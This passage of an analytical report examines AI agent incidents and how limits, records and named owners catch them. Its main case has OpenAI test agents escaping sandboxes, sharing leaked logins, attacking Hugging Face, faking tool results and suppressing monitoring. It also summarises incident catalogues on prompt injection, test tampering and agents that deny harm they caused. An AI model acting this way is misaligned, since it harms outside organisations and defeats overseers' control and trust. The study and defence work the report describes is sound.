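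Scale made the isolation harder to maintain. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the work of a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Bouke gives a formula for the chance that at least one of *N* agents escapes its limits, if each has a chance *F* of doing so and they act independently:

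1 − (1 − F)^N.

If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping, the chance that at least one of 20,000 agents escapes is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. A barrier that performs well in a test of a few hundred runs can therefore fail in a large deployment.

This case was unusual because the agents did not stay independent, which the formula also leaves out. One agent found 14 working Hugging Face logins on the public internet and posted them on the message board for the others. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

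Many agents had started looking for a way out because they could not do their task. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Bouke calculates that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as one of the other 700 (93/198 divided by 7/700). This figure compares tasks and does not directly measure how likely a single agent was to misbehave, but it is strong evidence that impossible tasks were a large part of the problem.

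The agents' written reasoning suggests that their main motive was curiosity about how the test was scored. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a summary of the findings that within four hours agents had developed a universal way to cheat. They then worried that the automatic scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. The most common reason agents gave for joining the attack on Hugging Face was to find out how the scorer worked. METR believes that OpenAI had never built the check they were worried about.

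Many agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. OpenAI reports that its models became over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in this test when it ran them with the instructions and surrounding software from its commercial products. It calls these experiments preliminary, and the result makes those products look good. Even if the figure is right, a hundredfold reduction would leave about 7 of the 700 attackers, and a single agent found the logins that the others used.

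### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI's staff saw parts of this behaviour more than six weeks before the intrusion. The dates come from OpenAI's report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents or Hugging Face did | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training exchanged notes and reached the internet | A team saw examples of both |
| 27 June | Agents scanned the internal network, which set off an alert | Responders found the message board; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
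| 5 July | A second alert followed the failure of the package service | Responders discovered that agents had administrator control and took the service offline |
| 7 July | – | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and reached the internet again | – |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | – |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face disclosed a security incident | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
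| 19 July | Agents attacked OpenAI's own systems, which set off a third alert | Staff started an investigation and stopped the test |
| 20 July | Hugging Face compared evidence with OpenAI | OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible |

The decision of 27 June matters most for judging the three mechanisms. The monitoring worked, somebody read the alert, and responders traced it to the right test and the right message board. OpenAI could also have stopped the run, but it had nobody who both connected these facts and had the job of acting on them. The report acknowledges that the message board's existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July.

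A named owner for the test might have made that connection, particularly if they had to approve its restart on 7 July, but the report doesn't establish this. An owner who wanted the test results could have accepted the same reassurance as everyone else, since responders had just repaired the flaws they knew about. The case for giving an independent person the power to refuse a restart is stronger than the case for merely recording an owner's name.

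The public broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the attack and shut it down without help, days before OpenAI connected the agents to it. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned what had happened when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some logins that its staff had found among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already cancelled them because an attacker had stolen them.

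California's later complaint alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says its own alert of 19 July came first. The difference matters to the company's reputation but less for preventing a repeat, because in either version at least six days passed between the end of the intrusion and the start of OpenAI's response, and the agents could have done further damage in that time.

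### Seventy thousand messages

The agents left more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, by METR's count, and OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. Two METR staff members and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, began reading on 29 July, 16 days after the intrusion ended. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

Three people could not read that much text in six days, so they had AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable", do most of the analysis. They also say their data missed a small part of the activity. The findings are therefore better evidence of the general pattern than of exact totals.

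Some agents had tried to corrupt the record. Greenblatt reports that more than 96 transcripts, over 7% of the total, contained false results from tool calls because an agent had disguised one command as another. All the examples the investigators saw were small tests that a reader would easily notice. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Both statements can be true if the agents never altered a stored log but sometimes caused the software to store a false result. A tamper-evident record would not have caught this, since nobody changed the entries after the software wrote them.

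When OpenAI later searched its training records, it found that cheating, probing of the surrounding systems and serious forms of unauthorised communication had all increased during training that contributed to the main model in the attack. The evidence existed before July, but OpenAI reports finding these patterns only in this later search. Training records protect a company much less if it searches them only after an accident.

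Hugging Face's team tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 logged events from the attack, but the models' safety filters blocked some of the work, according to the security news site The Record. Investigators who plan to use a model to read attack logs should therefore test it on similar logs beforehand.

METR's report is the closest thing to an independent account, though OpenAI decided which dates and questions it could cover and could redact non-public information. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They admit that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in influenced some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, its response or its planned repairs, so the table of warnings above relies largely on OpenAI's own account.

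### What OpenAI and Hugging Face changed

OpenAI's first changes were mostly to limits. It blocked ExploitGym from running, removed the package service from that research environment and required stronger isolation for every workload there. On 25 July it stopped all use and training of the main model involved. It now plans two independent layers of network isolation for risky work, so that one flaw should no longer be enough for an agent to reach the internet.

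It has also promised closer monitoring of agents' reasoning and a centralised process for responding to incidents. The centralised process addresses the failure of 27 June more directly than any network barrier could. Extra monitoring alerts, however, help only if the agents cannot reach the system that sends them. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI also disclosed in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

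Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists replaced credentials, stricter controls on its computing clusters, and alerts meant to reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The last change is probably a response to the timing of the intrusion, which began on a Saturday. According to OpenAI's report, the agents took less than 13 hours to get from one machine to administrative access across several clusters, so an alert that waited until Monday would have been of little use.

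### What California alleges

OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on 21 July, but governments wanted more than a voluntary account. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served one on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

The California Attorney General's Office, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. Medsker and Virmani similarly argue that people should look past a machine's autonomy to the decisions that made the harm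 possible. The warnings of May and June support the claim that OpenAI could have foreseen some kind of escape. It is harder to say whether anyone could have foreseen 700 agents attacking another company, and a court may not need to decide that.

The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If that is right, at least 53 were not disclosed. Some may have been trivial, since losing control could mean anything from a brief unauthorised connection to a serious attack, but outsiders cannot tell without details. Bouke notes that the United Nations' scientific panel on AI treated the largest of this year's incidents as an early warning of loss of human control.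 The panel called for incident reporting like that in aviation and medicine, which would make the public less dependent on what a company chooses to disclose.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted letters. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published. OpenAI published far more about this incident than most companies do about theirs, but it chose the subject and limits of what it published. A forum with legal powers does not have to accept those choices.

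The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and its public nuisance law, which covers interference with rights that many people share. It seeks court orders to change OpenAI's practices, repayment of improperly obtained money and the surrender of related profits. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. Counting violations differently, for example by the number of people misled, could produce a far larger sum. The orders and the surrender of profits would probably matter more to the company than the penalties.

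The court has not ruled on these allegations. But the case already has most of what Bovens means by accountability, because a forum demands an explanation and can seek consequences. The actor is the organisation as a whole, and no individual has to explain the decision to let the test continue on 27 June or to resume testing on 7 July.

### Eighty-four days before Australia heard

While reviewing earlier activity after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that one of its models had also entered Australian government systems in June. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) reports that the model was researching the cost of public healthcare. It used a public portal for statistics from Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and went beyond the parts that were open to the public. Nobody had asked it to attack anything. OpenAI later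 told the government that the model had needed no private account or password, so the portal's own restrictions had failed too.

The dates come mainly from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on the Guardian, TechCrunch and OpenAI's statement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) gives the same dates for the access and the notice.

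| Event | Date in 2026 | Time since the access |
|---|---|---|
| The model enters the portal | 18 June | – |
| OpenAI finds the activity | Mid-August | About 8 weeks |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 10 September | 84 days |
| The agency reads the email | 11 September | 85 days |
| The agency tells the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity | 15 September | 89 days |
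| The agency asks OpenAI for details | 22 September | 96 days |
| The government tells the public | 24 September | 98 days |

The government announced the incident to the public on 24 September, two weeks after OpenAI's notice (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Some accounts date the disclosure to the announcement rather than the notice.

OpenAI evidently had a record of what its model did, since it could find the activity months later, but for about eight weeks nobody there recognised what the record showed. This is a clearer example of an unread record than the Hugging Face case, where alerts reached people. After finding the activity, OpenAI took about four more weeks to send the notice. The company says it wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, but admits it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A short warning in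 August would have let the agency protect its systems and preserve its own logs while OpenAI continued investigating.

The five-paragraph notice then went to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. They took a day to read it and four more to tell the cybersecurity agency, and another week passed before Services Australia asked OpenAI a question. The delay on the Australian side was much shorter than OpenAI's, but the case shows how a missing contact can slow a response on both sides. OpenAI needed someone responsible for warning affected outsiders, and the Australian government needed an inbox where staff would treat such warnings as urgent.

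The two sides still disagree about what the model did. OpenAI says it accessed aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says it also wrote files to an internal server. Novaknown reports that this claim is under forensic investigation and does not appear in OpenAI's account. Both sides report no evidence that the model reached anyone's personal records. If the server's logs survive unaltered, they could settle whether it wrote the files. Separate records, kept by organisations with different interests, are most useful in disputes like this.

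### The television season that no agent deleted

An incident can also be blamed on the wrong culprit from the start. A headline reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show. Wang and colleagues checked the story and found that the broadcaster had investigated and blamed human error. Of the 253 incident reports they collected, this was one of only two that the most detailed source contradicted.

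The broadcaster's finding deserves more weight than the headline because its investigators could examine what happened internally, but the broadcaster was still judging itself. "Human error" is also broad enough to cover both pressing the wrong button and giving software access to the wrong folder. Someone could also call the Replit deletion human error, since a person or company had left live data accessible to the agent.

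An investigator therefore first has to establish which account issued the command, and then whether a person or an agent was using it. If agents work under employees' logins, the log may show only the employee's name. The employee or the agent could then take the blame for the other's mistake.

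## Which kinds of failure does each mechanism catch?

The best-known incidents may not be typical, so they cannot show which failures are common or which safeguard would help most. Catalogues of incidents are better evidence. Wang and colleagues, who call their framework ROGUE-AI, sorted the incidents in theirs by cause, then rebuilt about half of them offline to test whether the reported cause produced the harm.

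### Nine causes and three mechanisms

Wang and colleagues verified 244 of the 253 incidents they collected and kept the 199 in which an action the agent chose led to the reported harm. Two language models from different companies assigned each incident a single root cause, and a third model settled disagreements. If a report named several causes, the models used the one closest to the agent's decision.

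The causes and counts below come from that work, but Wang and colleagues did not assess how well limits, records or owners would catch each kind of failure. The ratings in the last three columns are this report's own judgements. They assume that software enforces the limit, that someone reads the record, and that the owner has the power to act.

| Root cause (incidents) | Limit | Record | Owner |
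|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction (82): the agent follows text planted in a web page, email or file | Prevents much of it, by blocking the transfer or payment that the text asks for | Reveals the source, if it includes what the agent read | Repairs: warns the people affected and cuts the agent's access |
| Unchecked authority (27): the agent takes a drastic step that nobody had to confirm | Prevents, by requiring confirmation or narrowing access | Reveals that no one approved the step | Prevents, if someone asks before launch why the agent has this power |
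| Goal overreach (27): the agent leaves its task or tampers with a test to reach its goal | Prevents, if it covers every way out | Reveals, sometimes early enough to stop a long run | Prevents some, by removing impossible tasks; repairs by stopping the run |
| Wrong target (25): the agent acts on the wrong database, file, recipient or amount | Prevents, if the wrong target is out of reach | Reveals what changed, which helps with repair | Repairs, by restoring data and telling customers |
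| Untrusted component (21): a tool or add-on is malicious, or changes after approval | Prevents later changes, but may miss a tool that was malicious from the start | Reveals which version ran, and where | Prevents some, by vetting suppliers; repairs by removing the tool |
| Instruction disregard (8): the agent breaks an explicit rule | Prevents, if software enforces the rule | Reveals, if it contains the facts the rule depends on | Prevents, by having important rules enforced |
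| Fabrication (6): the agent states something false and someone relies on it | Rarely prevents | Reveals, when a reader compares the claim with the evidence | Repairs, by correcting the claim and compensating people |
| Failure escalation (2): the agent's attempt to fix an error makes it worse | Prevents some, by capping attempts | Reveals the sequence, which helps with repair | Repairs, by taking over |
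| Manipulation (1): someone talks the agent into it | Prevents, if the action needs proof of authority | Reveals the conversation | Repairs, by reversing the action where possible |

Limits are the only mechanism that would usually prevent the harm, because they act before a tool call takes effect. One limit can also prevent harm from several causes. If an agent never receives the password to a live database, it can't wipe that database by mistake, on a stranger's instructions or despite a code freeze. Limits are least effective against fabrication. The AI support agent at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reportedly invented a login policy, and customers cancelled their subscriptions. The harm came from an ordinary reply, which a support agent has to be free to send.

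Records would reveal most of these failures but prevent few of them. Overreach is the main exception, because it can build up over hours or days, and someone who acts on the early entries can stop the rest. Owners would prevent failures mostly before launch, largely by choosing the limits. Even though they can't foresee the wording of a planted instruction, they can ask why an agent that reads strangers' emails can also send money.

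The counts are uncertain. A model relabelled 72 of the incidents without seeing the first labels and chose the same root cause for 55 of them, so the order of the four causes with 21 to 27 incidents each could easily change.

### Demonstrated attacks and real harm

Planted instructions account for 41% of the catalogue, mostly because security researchers often demonstrate them. Of the 199 incidents, 89 are researchers' attacks on commercial products, and 76 of those used planted instructions. In another 72, an agent in ordinary use harmed someone. Of those, 62 had no attacker and only 2 involved planted instructions. The most common causes were a wrong target (23) and unchecked authority (21).

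A company that divided its budget according to the full count would therefore spend most on a cause that accounted for only 2 of the 72 real harms. The measures that address wrong targets and unchecked authority are cheaper, and include separate credentials for live systems and confirmation before a deletion or payment.

Attacks still matter, and they make up a larger share of the cases in *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which collected 487 records of agent-related events. In 81 of them, a generative AI agent acted and someone suffered a real consequence. The registry labels 44 of those 81 as attacks seen in the wild and 34 as failures without an adversary.

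The two projects searched different sources and counted differently. The registry drew heavily on security advisories and threat reports, whereas Wang and colleagues put attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate group. The people who compiled the registry work for a company that sells agent security, and they acknowledge the conflict of interest. Even so, the registry's figures are a good reason not to treat "62 of 72" as a general rate. Both catalogues support the weaker claim that a large share of real harm needs no attacker, so defences that look only for malicious instructions will miss it.

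Attacks are also easier to overlook. Zhong and colleagues studied file misuse and found that, among reports that covered whether users noticed the harm, 8% of affected users never did. Security researchers reported these cases. They typically involved silent theft of passwords or keys, which is harder to notice than a deleted database.

### Removing only the blamed hazard

An incident report may be wrong about the cause, so Wang and colleagues test the reported cause. For each incident they rebuild, they make two offline copies of the agent's environment. One contains the reported hazard. The other, called the matched control, is meant to be identical except that it lacks the hazard. In the Replit case, the project's tests use the live database in the first copy and a temporary database in the second.

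The same model attempts the same task several times in each copy. Ordinary code then checks whether data has disappeared or money has moved, so the result does not depend on the agent's account of what it did. The effect of the hazard on a model *M* is

τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)],

where *h* is the harm, *H* means the hazard is present and *¬H* means it is absent. The word "do" marks a condition that the experimenters set themselves. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in 64 of 357 runs with a hazard and 1 of 549 control runs. Averaged over all the rebuilt incidents, the effect for this model was therefore about 0.18.

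Across five models from four companies, agents caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and at most 1% of runs without it, so removing the hazard removed nearly all of the harm in these settings. The 18% to 33% range doesn't measure how likely an agent is to do damage at work, because the researchers put a known hazard in its path every time.

Differences between the rebuilt incidents explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, while differences between the models tested explained only 2%. A deployer will therefore probably prevent more harm by separating the test database from the live one than by switching to a rival model. Newer models may still help. Claude Sonnet 5.5, tested separately on 63 of the rebuilt incidents, caused harm in 12% of runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same set.

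The paper also reports reproducing the harm in 89% of its 108 rebuilt cases. The five models caused no harm in 51 of them. The researchers later reproduced the harm in 39 of those 51, 23 by using older or weaker models and 16 by adjusting the setup, for example by giving the agent more turns. So the 89% figure mostly supports the reports' explanations and is weaker evidence of how current models behave.

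Rebuilding a case from a short report also involves guesswork. When another model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, only 6 of its versions matched the first ones on whether the harm recurred.

### Which defences worked

Wang and colleagues also ran about half of the rebuilt incidents with defences from the original report or the vendor's fix. They then tried variants in which the same harmful action took a different form. The totals below are for all five models combined.

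| Kind of defence | Runs with harm | Runs with harm when the action changed form |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, labels or a model that monitors actions | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tool calls, such as lists of allowed actions, narrow credentials and caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |

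Each row covers a different set of incidents, so the small gaps between rows mean little. The jump from 4% to 28% is more informative. The checks that failed usually matched the wording or form of an action. One check blocked the web addresses that a site had listed as off limits, but when the researchers moved the data to an unlisted address, GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three runs.

Approval of add-on tools had a similar weakness. In one reconstructed incident, a tool's description changed after the user had approved it. Agents caused harm in 15 of 16 runs when approval depended on the tool's name, and in none of 16 when it depended on a fingerprint of the full description, which the software checked at every call.

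The perfect score for confirmation shows what an ideal approver could achieve. The simulated user never got tired and approved only actions that the task had asked for. Real people do much worse. Fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command. A real user may also be the one who wrote the careless request.

Confirmation had an uncertain effect on useful work. GPT-5.6-luna finished 7 of 27 tasks with it, compared with 94 of 234 without any defence. The other four models finished a larger share with confirmation. These totals mix different incidents, so we can't tell from them how much work confirmation prevents.

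Data-flow tracking looks more promising for cases like the leaked email. The software labels information by its source and follows it through the agent's work. It could mark text from customer B's record and block it from a message to customer A, even though the agent is allowed to read the record and send the message. But someone still has to decide which flows are forbidden, and 141 runs is a small sample.

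### Rules and warnings

Instructions were again a weak substitute for enforced limits. Wang and colleagues ran 70 agents in separate containers to recreate the first step of the Hugging Face incident. Half could not finish their task because another agent had a key they needed. A line in a configuration file mentioned a shared message board, and 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests there. When that line mentioned a read-only site instead, none of the 70 posted, although the board was still running.

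In another run with 100 agents, a rule against messaging other workers failed to keep agents off the board. Of the 50 agents without a key, 39 posted anyway. This does not mean that the rule made things worse, because that run also included an extra sentence about scoring. Removing the board would have prevented the posts however the agents interpreted the rule.

Warnings about the specific danger worked better than rules. For each model, the researchers chose 7 to 11 rebuilt incidents in which it usually caused harm, then changed one thing at a time.

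| What the researchers changed | Runs with harm, lowest to highest of the five models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% to 98% |
| Added a neutral note after each tool result | 83% to 98% |
| Repeated the rule in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| Stated the hazard but not its consequence | 58% to 82% |
| Stated the hazard and its consequence | 2.5% to 62% |

In the Replit case, the most effective note was a warning to the agent that running the tests would drop the live database. With notes of this kind, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 of 40 runs. The neutral note of the same length made little difference, so the wording mattered, not just the interruption.

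People can only write warnings about hazards they know of. Someone who knows that the tests share the live database can usually separate the two, which is safer than a warning that some models ignored more than half the time. Warnings are most useful for hazards that are too expensive to remove or that the agent must work near.

The researchers also replayed the harmful step in 208 runs, changing one detail each time. In 63 of them, the harm depended on the task including a request for that step or putting the agent under pressure. A person who writes or reviews the agent's tasks can correct this.

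### What the log shows and the agent omits

The same experiments show why a record needs more than the agent's own words. Wang and colleagues used a model to review 164 harmful runs by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent had received a tool result that showed the hazard, such as a list of files with no content, before it acted. In all 164, the agent acted without first naming the hazard in its own text. Searching that text for signs of concern would have found nothing, but a log of tool results would have contained evidence of the hazard in about two-fifths of the runs.

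The agents' closing messages were little better. Gemini 3.5 Flash left out or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs, and GPT-5.6-luna did so in 18 of 49. The evaluator METR keeps a separate list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. Of its 44 entries, 25 involved both overreach and some form of deception. METR was looking for deliberate misconduct, so that share can't be applied to agents in general, but it does show that the most worrying agents are also among the least reliable at reporting what they did.

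Of the 290 reports in Zhong and colleagues' study, 207 involved confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. Among the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened in 68%, apologised in 21% and gave a false account in 11%. Most of the agents that carried on were probably unaware of the damage. Software that recorded which files changed would have helped both the agent and the user.

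But finding damage doesn't always mean it can be undone. Where the reports described recovery, 31% of losses were easy to reverse, 29% took substantial effort and 40% were at least partly permanent. Leaked passwords and keys are in the last group, because the exposure can't be reversed. A log can show which files were deleted, but the user needs a backup to restore them.

Limits often failed to prevent the loss. Failures of the agent software's safeguards contributed to it in 147 of the study's 290 reports. In 77 of those, the software controlled its built-in file tools, but the command line offered a way around them. An agent that could not delete a file with the built-in tool could sometimes delete it by typing a command.

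### Looking for owners in the data

Information about named owners is much harder to find in these catalogues, because none of them labels incidents by whether a named person was accountable for the agent, what that person could change, or whether anyone questioned that person. The closest measure is of human oversight in general.

In *The CASE Framework*, Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) coded 62 agent incidents by the kind of control that failed. They defined an oversight failure as one where a person was in a position to intervene but lacked the capacity, understanding or authority to do so. Oversight failure was the primary cause of only 2 incidents but was present in 43 (69%).

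The coding rule explains much of the gap. When several controls failed, the primary cause was the earliest one that could have interrupted the incident, and the agent's design usually came first. If an agent has access it doesn't need and its overworked supervisor misses the danger, the incident counts as a design failure. The figure of 2 therefore understates how often oversight failed.

The 69% figure is also uncertain. When models from two companies coded the incidents independently, their lists of secondary causes had an average overlap of 0.173, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The first author settled disagreements, but a figure that depends so much on who does the coding supports only the modest conclusion that weak oversight often accompanies other failures. The study can't show how often a better supervisor would have prevented the harm.

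*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports. Only 48 were tagged as having a public response from a developer, deployer or other party. Accountability was no better when a responsible party could be identified. Many incidents drew little or no formal response even though a large technology company had both built and run the system.

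Most of these incidents did not involve agents. The number is also low partly because editors began tagging responses only in 2023, so some labels are missing. A company may also have compensated someone privately. Still, the finding fits the distinction between a name and an owner. Even when everyone knows which company ran the system, the victim may get no explanation unless a forum can demand one.

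In six of the 22 incidents in Bouke's audit, the agent had a task it could not complete within its permitted scope. In one of these, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort the task, but the abort command was misconfigured and did not work. The agent tried to give up seven more times. Before launch, an owner could have checked that the task was possible and that the agent had a working way to stop.

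### The incidents nobody reports

All these catalogues contain harm that happened and that somebody noticed and chose to describe, so they leave out most of the cases in which a mechanism worked. Kumar and colleagues write that "controls that hold are seldom reported". In 390 of their 487 records, the sources give no information on how the controls performed.

Suppose agents make 10,000 attempts to act outside their scope, and enforced limits block 9,900 of them. The other 100 cause harm, and the public hears about 50. Limits stopped 99% of the attempts, but all 50 public reports describe a limit that failed or was missing.

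Bouke's audit has this problem. The environment let an out-of-scope action take effect in 20 of the 22 incidents, and the other two were experiments that the designers had confined to a sandbox. This does not show that *b* in the formula *e* = *a* × *b* is about 0.9, because the reports do not count failed attempts.

The audit also required a first-hand report from a developer, evaluator or public body. A business that loses files is unlikely to publish a technical report about it. As a result, 21 of the 22 incidents come from evaluations, training or internal tests, and only one from an agent in ordinary use.

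Good owners are even less visible than good limits. Suppose that 60% of reported incidents involve an agent with a named owner. If 90% of all agents have owners, an agent with an owner is only a sixth as likely to appear in the catalogue as one without. If 30% have owners, it is three and a half times as likely. Nobody knows what share of agents have owners, so the incident count alone can't show whether agents with owners are more or less likely to appear.

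Undetected damage biases the evidence about records in the other direction. A company with good logs finds more incidents and may disclose more of them, while one that keeps no logs can appear to have a clean history. OpenAI found its model's visit to the Australian Medicare portal by searching records of old activity, and without those records the incident might never have been counted.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) separates three factors that affect a raw count of incidents: how readily people report them, how much people use the systems, and how often that use causes harm. A rise in any of the three raises the count, so a change in the count does not by itself show that using the systems has become more or less harmful.

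| Tempting conclusion | Figures behind it | What else could explain them |
|---|---|---|
| Limits nearly always fail | An out-of-scope action took effect in 20 of Bouke's 22 incidents | People seldom report blocked attempts |
| Human approval makes agents safer | In the registry of Kumar and colleagues, real harm appears in 8% of records where a person had to approve actions and 54% where the agent was fully autonomous | 23 of the 25 records with approval are flaws that researchers disclosed or demonstrated, which rarely hurt anyone |
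| Agents are having more accidents per task | Incidents without an attacker in the catalogue of Wang and colleagues rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in ten months of 2026 | More people are using agents and reporting on them |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents are the riskiest | The same catalogue links 53 incidents to Anthropic and 50 to OpenAI | Both have many users and publish incidents from their own tests |

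The large gap in real harm between records with approval and those with full autonomy can be misleading. When Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for their full registry as if every level of autonomy had the same mix of attacks, accidents and research findings, real harm appeared in 41% of records with approval and 45% of those with full autonomy. Even these adjusted figures are weak evidence, because the registry has so few real incidents involving approval.

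Combining the catalogues does not remove the bias, because they share sources and often list the same incidents. The Replit deletion appears in at least three of them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) assembled 695 incidents, the largest of the agent-only collections, but drew them from two public repositories that rely on media reports. Telukunta and colleagues took 35 of their 62 incidents from one of the same repositories. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) adds that such databases mostly hold high-level information, which is seldom enough to show exactly which control failed.

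Catalogues can still show that a type of failure occurs and help researchers decide what to test. Controlled comparisons like those in ROGUE-AI can show whether removing a hazard or adding a limit reduces harm in that setting. Neither method can rank limits, records and owners by how much harm each prevents in working companies, because researchers would need to know how many agents had each mechanism and how often nothing went wrong.

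Deployers already have some of the missing numbers. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends logging near misses, which are failures caught before they took effect, and working with companies to study their private audit data. Aviation has long collected confidential reports of near misses. For agents, a checkpoint could count the calls it blocks with little extra effort. Deployers would need to record owners' work separately, because when an owner narrows an agent's access, later logs don't show what would have happened otherwise.

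## Do the three strengthen or weaken one another?

Limits, records and owners depend on one another in a working company, although incident catalogues treat them as separate safeguards. The email agent's owner decides what the checkpoint blocks, the checkpoint writes the log, and the owner can learn from the log that the rules are too loose. Because of these connections, a failure in one mechanism can also spread to the next.

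### One checkpoint, two jobs

A checkpoint has to receive a tool call before it can block it, so it is a good place to record the call too. Aegis stores each call's arguments and result with the policy decision, and it keeps "allowed", "blocked", "pending" and "approved" as distinct states. Nian and colleagues cite these records in reply to people who think blocking matters more than auditing, because somebody may still have to explain a blocked call or trace an allowed one.

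Developers don't get such a checkpoint automatically. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an audit of three frameworks, the software kits developers use to build agents. All three controlled which tools an agent could use, but none checked the details of individual calls by default. With those defaults, an agent given an email tool could write to anyone.

Using one checkpoint to both limit and log actions also creates a shared weakness, because an action that bypasses it, as some did in Kodathala's test, is neither limited nor logged.

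### From old logs to new limits

Records can improve limits in return. The simplest method is to compare the permissions an agent holds with those it has used. If the email agent has opened only the files of customers it was serving, its owner can probably remove the rest of its access without breaking anything. But Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, warn that an agent may still need a permission it did not use in one run. For example, an agent that prepares annual statements may seem to have too much access during the eleven months when it isn't preparing them.

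Software can also learn limits from past runs. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes Agent-Sentry, which learns an agent's normal patterns of action and flags departures from them. In two sets of tests, it stopped 94.3% of otherwise successful planted instructions and let 95.1% of harmless runs through, which means it stopped about one harmless run in twenty. Such a system can also learn to treat bad behavior as normal, for example if the email agent has always searched the whole customer database.

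Telukunta and colleagues propose giving an agent more freedom while its record is good and less when it is bad. A company might tolerate errors in 0.1% of 20,000 decisions, a budget of 20 mistakes. As the agent used up that budget, more of its actions would need human approval. The proposal depends on somebody finding the mistakes. If nobody checked the agent's log, it would seem to have its whole budget left and would keep its freedom.

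Records can help an approver too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may be in earlier steps. Its design shows the approver where the data in a proposed action came from. For example, an approver who sees only a draft email may not realise that one paragraph came from another customer's file.

### Do people set good limits?

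Logs do not change permissions, so an owner has to read them and decide which permissions to tighten. No study appears to have measured how well named owners do this, but Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested ordinary users in a similar role. The 113 participants had no professional software background. Each supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

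One group of participants approved or refused every action, and a model reviewed the actions for a second group. The rest wrote standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

The people who wrote rules got the weakest protection. They blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than people who judged every action, and 14.5 points less than the model did. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and they often agreed when the agent asked. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, 133 had a participant's approval.

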